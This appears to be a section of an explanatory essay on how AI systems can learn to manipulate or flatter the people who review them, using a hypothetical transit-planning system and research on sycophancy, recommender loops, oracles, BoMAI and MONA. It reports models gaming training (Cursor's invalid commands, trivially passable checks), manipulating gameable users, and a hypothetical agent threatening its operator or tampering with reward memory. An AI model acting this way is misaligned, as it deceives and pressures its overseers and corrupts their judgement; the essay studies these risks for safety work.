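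Testing versions of a model is even less likely to reveal behaviour that appears only with certain people. When 2% of the simulated therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A tester who didn't resemble those users would have received good advice.

### Loops with no concept of a person

A recommender system is supposed to predict what its users will click. It can improve its predictions by learning users' interests, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second possibility in a simulation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes.

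At each step of the simulation, a user of some type arrives, a small neural network chooses the topic of the page's top article, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic at the top makes that type of user more interested in it. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The network received only the user's type and the click, and had no concept of interest, loyalty or boredom.

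Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so its results aren't evidence that real recommenders drive their users away. They wanted to know whether the training method could make the changes larger. They trained 20 networks in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. This outer loop improved the predictions faster, but it also changed the audience faster and moved users' interests further from where they started.

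A simpler experiment shows how an outer loop can do this. A program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but gained it a full point on the next step. The researchers trained the programs on the immediate reward only, so they should always have defected, and without an outer loop they almost always did. When the researchers added an outer loop that kept copying the highest scorers in a large group, the programs often cooperated. A program that had cooperated on the previous step had an extra point when the researchers compared scores, so the copying favoured programs that tended to cooperate.

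In the same way, developers could, by choosing among versions, give a transit system a long-term strategy that its training didn't reward. Suppose they train it to win approval for each report separately, but keep the version with the most approvals over three months. If a version's early reports got reviewers used to thin evidence, its later reports would win approval more easily, and the developers might keep it without realising why it did better.

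This qualifies Kumar and Garrabrant's claim, since an outer loop can be weaker than pressure inside the system and still produce behaviour that the inner training would not. It also supports their reasoning about frequency, because cooperation became more common when Krueger and colleagues compared the programs more often and used larger groups, and few developers compare dozens of versions every ten steps.

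A change in who reads the reports could raise approval without anyone's judgement changing. Suppose five reviewers approve 80% of the system's plans and five approve 40%, for an average of 60%. If three of the sceptical reviewers get fed up and go back to planning by hand, the average for the remaining seven rises to about 69%. A developer who looked only at the approval rate might conclude that the plans had improved and train the next version on them.

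Systems can also learn to exploit the way developers convert human responses into scores. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its coding model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, and so avoided a bad score. At another point, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues found and corrected both problems. Neither tactic required information about a particular programmer, although the second changed what programmers experienced.

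### Revised tasks and loops inside one deployment

Suppose a transport office asks an AI system to plan a comfortable network and rejects its report. The next year, the office asks for the same thing, but with the costs on the first page and no ridership forecasts beyond ten years. The system has received no reply, and its parameters may be the same as before. But if it can read ordinary language, it could infer from the new request that the reviewer disliked the long-range forecasts, even if it had no record of having written any.

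Developers who block replies but pass on a revised task therefore delay and shorten run-time observation but do not eliminate it. The delay depends only on how soon someone writes the next task. A change of wording can also take effect much sooner than retraining. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and reduced much of its bad behaviour late on Sunday by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

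Saved notes can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. In a transit office, the equivalent might be last month's draft, with the reviewer's deletions, kept in a project folder that the system reads before each report.

When a system receives replies, they can influence it within a single conversation. Each answer a language model gives is based on the conversation so far, so a person's earlier replies affect its next message without any change to its parameters. Williams and colleagues tested how much a model could learn from those replies by giving gameable and other users identical openings, so that only the rest of the conversation could distinguish them. After training, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other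 users. There were equal numbers of each, so about 79% of the harmful conversations were with gameable users. The model therefore distinguished the two groups fairly well but misclassified many people.

During training, that model had learned which features of a reply distinguished these users. Without replies, it could not have told them apart, but it would have retained the tactics that worked on each kind. The evidence about longer loops is weaker. In exploratory tests with conversations of up to ten turns, training was so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. The researchers attributed this to their training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

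A feedback loop inside a deployment also doesn't need a conversation. Suppose the office leaves the transit system running for a year to revise timetables and write passenger notices, and gives it weekly ticket sales and complaint counts. The system could compare each notice with the following week's complaints and keep the wording that produced the fewest, including wording that merely makes it harder to find out how to complain. Its developers might think of the complaint counts as transport data rather than human feedback.

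### One reviewer or a group

Revising a system's task is the easiest way to fit it to one overseer, because a single sentence can describe what that person disliked. A saved draft showing the reviewer's deletions has the same effect. The system doesn't need retraining, but it must understand the text and have some reason to use it to win approval.

Training on ratings from many people fits a system to the group. A reviewer who supplies one rating in 1,000 has little effect on the result, and the system will mostly learn tactics that work on people in general. It can learn more specific tactics if the input contains a cue, such as a profile or a district's red header. Even then, it learns how people associated with that cue tended to respond, and it may be wrong about the individual.

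When people choose among versions of a system, the system comes to fit the people who choose. If the developers test the transit system and the office never sees the rejected versions, the result will suit the developers' blind spots. It will also suit the reviewer's blind spots to the extent that the reviewer and the developers overlook the same things. Outputs that change later data also mostly affect groups, because they change who uses the system and what those users come to expect.

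These differences shrink as the group gets smaller. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Cursor's model to specific organisations, and some organisations have very few reviewers. If one reviewer in a small transport office rates every practice report, picks every new version and writes every task, all of these routes fit the system to that reviewer. Fifty accept-or-reject verdicts a year would supply at most 50 bits, probably too few for the system to learn the reviewer's preferences from scratch. They could be enough if the system already knew the few ways in which reviewers usually differ and only had to identify which kind this reviewer was.

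## What restricting observation achieves and what it costs

A transport office can interrupt the adaptive loop without retraining the system by limiting how the system acts, what it observes or how it adjusts. These measures differ in how much they reduce the system's usefulness and in what kind of influence it can still have.

| Measure | What it interrupts | What influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
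| One answer and no reply | Receiving a response | A fixed report that works on most readers |
| No memory between tasks | Using a response in later tasks | Adaptation within one conversation |
| Fixed answer formats | Acting, by limiting what the system can say | The choice among the permitted answers |
| Delayed or pooled verdicts | Linking a response to a particular report | Slow learning about what works on average |
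| Reviewers the system cannot tell apart | Linking a response to a particular person | Tactics that work on the whole group |

### Where the measures leak

Allowing the system only one answer is the strictest measure. It prevents the system from responding to objections that nobody foresaw. But it does not limit what that answer says, and in the largest persuasion experiments a short fixed message was about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation.

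An office that wants conversations could instead erase the system's memory after each task. The reviewer can then question the system for an hour, and the system can adapt throughout, but it starts the next task from the same point as the last. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires this of the part of LawZero's Scientist AI that makes predictions. That part keeps nothing from one query to the next, which makes it harder to carry out any strategy that takes several queries. A transport office would also have to erase any saved drafts and reviewers' notes that the system rereads.

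Fixed answer formats limit how much the system can influence a reader, whatever it knows. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a "low-bandwidth oracle". An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and a low-bandwidth one must choose its answer from a list that people have checked in advance. At the extreme, the only answers are yes and no. The transit system might choose one of eight route plans drawn up by the office's own engineers, with no report attached, so it could not describe the plan it chose more favourably than the others.

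An oracle's choice of answer can still have effects. If it predicts which share will rise most next week and investors believe it, their buying may raise that share's price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't change when the answer is announced.

Short answers can also combine into a message that is too long to trust. Suppose developers trust any message of up to five bits, but need ten bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, both oracles' rewards depend on the combined message, and the oracles could jointly produce a ten-bit message that nobody has approved. Developers can prevent this by checking the first answer, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. For the same reason, when a single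 oracle answers many questions, developers should reward each answer separately, so that the oracle gains nothing from a plan spread over several answers.

Pooling verdicts gives the system less detail about each one. If the office reports only that it accepted seven of the last ten plans, the system doesn't learn which three the office rejected. But it could still write confidently one month and cautiously the next, and compare the totals. Delay limits how many times a year the system can adjust, but it doesn't remove any information.

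Hiding reviewers' identities forces the system to treat them alike as long as nothing else distinguishes them, but free text usually does. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify scientists who had been interviewed about their use of AI, using transcripts that the publisher had partly redacted to protect them. An AI agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, named two wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves, so these numbers are uncertain.

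In a separate test, they matched the comments of Hacker News users to profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. With the method set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older technique that did not use language models. The task gets easier as the number of candidates falls, and a transport office may have only four reviewers. The system could tell them apart without their names, just by linking this month's complaint about forecasts to one that sounded similar last month. An office that wants its reviewers to be indistinguishable should probably pass on only their verdicts.

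### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

All five measures leave in place any incentive the system has to win approval. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes both the incentive and the observation.

Someone asks the oracle to predict a quantity, such as next year's ridership on a tram line. The oracle answers, and a random mechanism then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Occasionally, perhaps once in a hundred questions, the mechanism hides the answer from everyone. This is called an *erasure*. An automated system waits for the real ridership figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If $F$ is the true figure and $o$ is the answer, the reward is

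$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if not. The score $S$ has to be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the oracle gets the best expected score by giving its honest average estimate. The negative of the squared error, $-(F-o)^2$, is one such rule. If ridership is equally likely to be 10,000 or 20,000, the best answer under this rule is 15,000.

The oracle gains nothing by giving a flattering or alarming answer, because it receives no reward when anyone reads the answer, whatever they do with it. It has also shut down by then, so it sees no reactions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* describes the oracle as lacking the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) represent this with two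 copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, with the reward attached only to the second.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25 units. When people did see it, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, as if investors and customers had responded to the news. For a company that would have earned 6, a published forecast of 6 produced a profit of

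$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$$

The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would instead have had an incentive to forecast 10.5, because publishing that forecast would make it come true.

The design therefore gives up some accuracy about the actual world, which is sometimes an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that lead someone to prevent the harm. A counterfactual oracle can predict dangerous crowding on a platform without losing any reward when the office reads the prediction and widens the platform. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so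 the office would not have to hide any real answers.

Hiding answers is a burden in the original design. A forecast of ridership on a new line is informative only if the city sometimes builds the line without having read the forecast, because otherwise the automated system has nothing to measure. After an erasure, the office must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. The automated scorer must also be impossible to manipulate.

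The biggest limitation for the transit example is that many tasks don't fit the design. Nobody can score "a plan that the transport office can approve" without showing the plan to the office. The counterfactual oracle could supply forecasts for the report, but something else would have to write it. Honest forecasts also influence people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an oracle's answers affect the world through its users' decisions, even if the oracle only tries to predict correctly.

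### An agent whose goal ends when the door opens

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) for tasks that need a person to judge the answer. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

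BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until the episode ends and its rewards are fixed. A plan to gain money or influence outside the room therefore could not increase that episode's reward. The room also restricts observation, since BoMAI receives nothing from outside except what the operator types.

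BoMAI observes the operator closely. Within an episode, it can adapt its actions to the operator's replies. It also uses its record of earlier episodes to predict the next one, so by the hundredth episode it could have a good model of a regular operator. Cohen and colleagues were trying to prevent an AI from seeking power over the world, and letting BoMAI see the operator's replies does little harm to that aim. They acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that its answers will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct answer.

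They regard this as a problem that people can safely work on by trial and error. If a convincing proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators can return better informed in the next episode and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its new proposal. That is reasonable if the alternative is a catastrophe, but a transport office that acted on the faulty proposal would still have built the wrong tram line.

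BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues take this more seriously, but they don't think it is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by going home and doing nothing.

A subtler gap in the safety argument is that rewards are stored as numbers in a computer's memory, which someone could alter later. BoMAI might come to believe that its true reward is whatever the memory ends up containing, and trick the operator into starting some process outside that changes it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work, concludes that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent may believe in a different diagram.

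To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour theories of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that a sufficiently accurate theory needs more memory if it also tracks the outside world during the episode than if it tracks only the room. Under this assumption, they prove that as the memory penalty increases, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1. The proof doesn't establish how many episodes this takes. As preliminary evidence for the assumption, they compared ten standard test environments and found that successful programs generally used larger neural networks in the more complex ones. BoMAI itself could never run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

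In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a practical form of short-sightedness on language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early step for making later steps score better. In one test, a model wrote checks for a piece of code and then wrote the code. With ordinary training, it learned to write checks that were trivially easy to pass. The MONA method instead rewards each step on its own and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. With this method, the model wrote better checks and better code, although it scored lower on the flawed measure that the ordinary model had learned to exploit.

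In a conversation with a transit reviewer, this kind of training would remove the reward for spending the first five messages building trust to exploit in the sixth, but not the reward for flattery in any one message. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, and that the system still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of each step. The overseer's estimate also has to come from judgement rather than from watching how things turn out, because the multi-step tricks could return when actual outcomes influence the approval.

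Developers could undo any of these designs by releasing whichever version reviewers liked best. Bengio and colleagues also try to prevent this, by forbidding developers to choose among versions of their predictor based on what happened after deployment. Developers may add observations from deployment to the data for a later training run, but only as facts for the predictor to explain. The next version might therefore learn that reviewers reject long-range forecasts, but its training would not reward it for getting a report accepted.

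The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions that include one about how rare such predictors are to begin with. The proof covers harms that require many coordinated errors. Getting one slanted report past one reviewer doesn't require that, so the proof offers a transport office little direct reassurance. Removing the reward for approval should still help.

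### An information budget for the transit office

If an office lets some verdicts through, it can estimate the most that the system could learn from them. Each accept-or-reject verdict supplies at most one bit. If reviewers come in 16 equally common types that differ in what persuades them, identifying a reviewer's type takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, since $2^{33}$ is roughly 8.6 billion.

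| Verdicts from one reviewer | Remembered individually | Remembered only as a total | No memory between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 3.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |

The table gives the most information the system could carry into its next task. Ten remembered verdicts could in principle reveal the reviewer's type, with six bits to spare, but could not single out a person from the world's population. A thousand could do both many times over. If the office reports only the total number of acceptances, there are 1,001 possible totals, so the system can learn at most about ten bits instead of a thousand. A system without memory carries nothing over, however many tasks it does, but if it may resubmit a rejected plan, it can use the rejection within that task.

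These are upper limits, and the system would usually learn much less. If the office accepts 90% of plans, each verdict supplies at most 0.47 bits, because the result is usually predictable. Verdicts also depend on the quality of the routes, the budget and the reviewer's mood, and later ones often repeat what earlier ones revealed. Suppose half of the reviewer types accept 80% of reports that contain long-range forecasts, and the other half accept 60%. One verdict on such a report supplies only about 0.035 bits about which half the reviewer belongs to. Ten such verdicts would supply at most 0.35 bits, and collecting four bits at that rate would take at least 115 verdicts. This channel is therefore a small risk for an office that runs ten tasks a year, but a concern for one that runs a thousand with the same reviewer.

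Written comments reveal a reviewer's identity far faster than verdicts do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calculates that knowing someone lives in a particular US postal area, which had 452 residents, provides nearly 24 bits of information about who they are. Adding their birthday brings the total to about 32. A reviewer who mentions both in passing has almost identified themselves. Identifying them from verdicts alone would take at least 33 verdicts.

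But a system can identify a person without being able to predict them. The reviewer's name doesn't reveal whether they distrust forecasts unless the system can look up something they have written or done, so the 33 bits might be useless to a system without web access or old files. Conversely, four bits about the reviewer's type could be enough for the system to choose the most persuasive report, even if thousands of other people have the same type. An office that worries about manipulation should therefore care more about which facts reach the system than about whether those facts identify the reviewer.

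The budget limits only what observation can add, and says nothing about what a fixed report could achieve at zero bits.

### What the office gives up

A system that receives no replies cannot get clarification about its task. For example, "comfortable" might mean more seats, fewer changes or less crowding, and a planner that guesses wrong wastes time. The system could submit a plan for each meaning, but that works only for ambiguities it notices. Some safety proposals rely on observing people to resolve such ambiguities. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Everitt, Kumar and colleagues include in their comparison, only the person initially knows the goal, and the system infers it from their actions. Blocking observation rules out this method at run time.

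Mistakes also last longer. A reviewer talking with the system can point out an error in a table of travel times within a minute. A system that sees only quarterly totals might repeat the error for three months and then learn only that acceptances had fallen. The counterfactual oracle learns even more slowly, because it gets feedback only from erasures. If the office hid one answer in a hundred, the oracle would need about 50,000 questions to learn from 500 of them. MONA has a different drawback. A system trained to take only steps whose value its overseer can foresee will miss good strategies that no overseer would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

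The most disputed drawback of restricting observation is weaker supervision of how a system reasons. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) presents a conversation about this between Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Thoughts on Human Models*, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who also worked on the vase experiment and on MONA. They discussed whether to train AI systems with human feedback on the systems' reasoning, which is also a way for a system to learn about people.

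By then Garrabrant had revised the original argument, which said that modelling people is close to manipulating them. Garrabrant now explained closeness in terms of what an overseer can detect. Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but they would have no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people is trying to manipulate them or to help them in the intended way. Forbidding all thinking about people would therefore be easier than permitting only the harmless kind.

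Shah first argued that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, not on who supplies the feedback. Shah agreed that some tasks, such as sales and marketing, encourage a system to model people more than physics does, and that developers should favour physics. Garrabrant replied that people who supervise reasoning convey information about themselves, whatever the task. Shah accepted this and restated it as a difference between feedback on results and feedback on the process that led to them. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, as when a program checks whether a bridge design would stand. But feedback on the process will carry a lot of information about the people who give it, unless there is some correct way of judging reasoning that doesn't depend on them.

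Shah still preferred to supervise the process. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may reason in ways that nobody can follow, and Shah thought that good oversight could keep a system from manipulating people even if it had learned about them. Shah also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people, since a very capable one with goals of its own might have reason to learn about them and could do so quickly. Garrabrant thought the two approaches carried different kinds of risk, and wanted researchers to work on both because neither looked safe enough.

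For the transit system, part of this loss is avoidable. With run-time observation blocked, a reviewer can still read the system's reasoning, see that it chose daily averages because they hide the rush hour, and reject the plan. But the office can no longer tell the system this and have it reason differently next time. If the reviewer tells the developers instead, and they retrain the system, the correction arrives later and carries some information about the reviewer. Shah's distinction suggests using feedback on results wherever a program can check them, as with travel times, and saving human comments for reasoning that no program can evaluate.

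### Restricting the purpose of the loop

Rosenberg proposes that regulators consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around people for the purpose of persuasion. For example, they could ban platforms from tracking users' emotional reactions in real time through their voices, faces or other bodily signals. The proposal targets companies that sell influence to sponsors, and it restricts what a system may do with a response, so a navigation app could still recalculate routes and a transit system could still ask what "comfortable" means. It would therefore avoid most of the drawbacks of blocking replies altogether.

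A rule about how a system uses replies would be harder to enforce than a rule against receiving them. An inspector can check whether a system receives replies, but it is much harder to establish their purpose, since the same question about a customer's budget can serve the customer or the sponsor. The specific ban on tracking emotions is easier to check, but it does not cover ordinary text, which was all that the large persuasion experiments with language models used. Rosenberg also expects platforms to record which arguments work best on each user and to improve with every conversation. A limit on memory would stop that, but a ban on reading faces would not.

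A rule about purpose also assumes that somebody has the purpose. It would apply fairly clearly to a chatbot that a company instructed to sell sponsored books. It is less clear how it would apply to a transit system that learned to please reviewers because its developers trained it on ratings, when nobody at the company or the transport office wanted it to persuade anyone.
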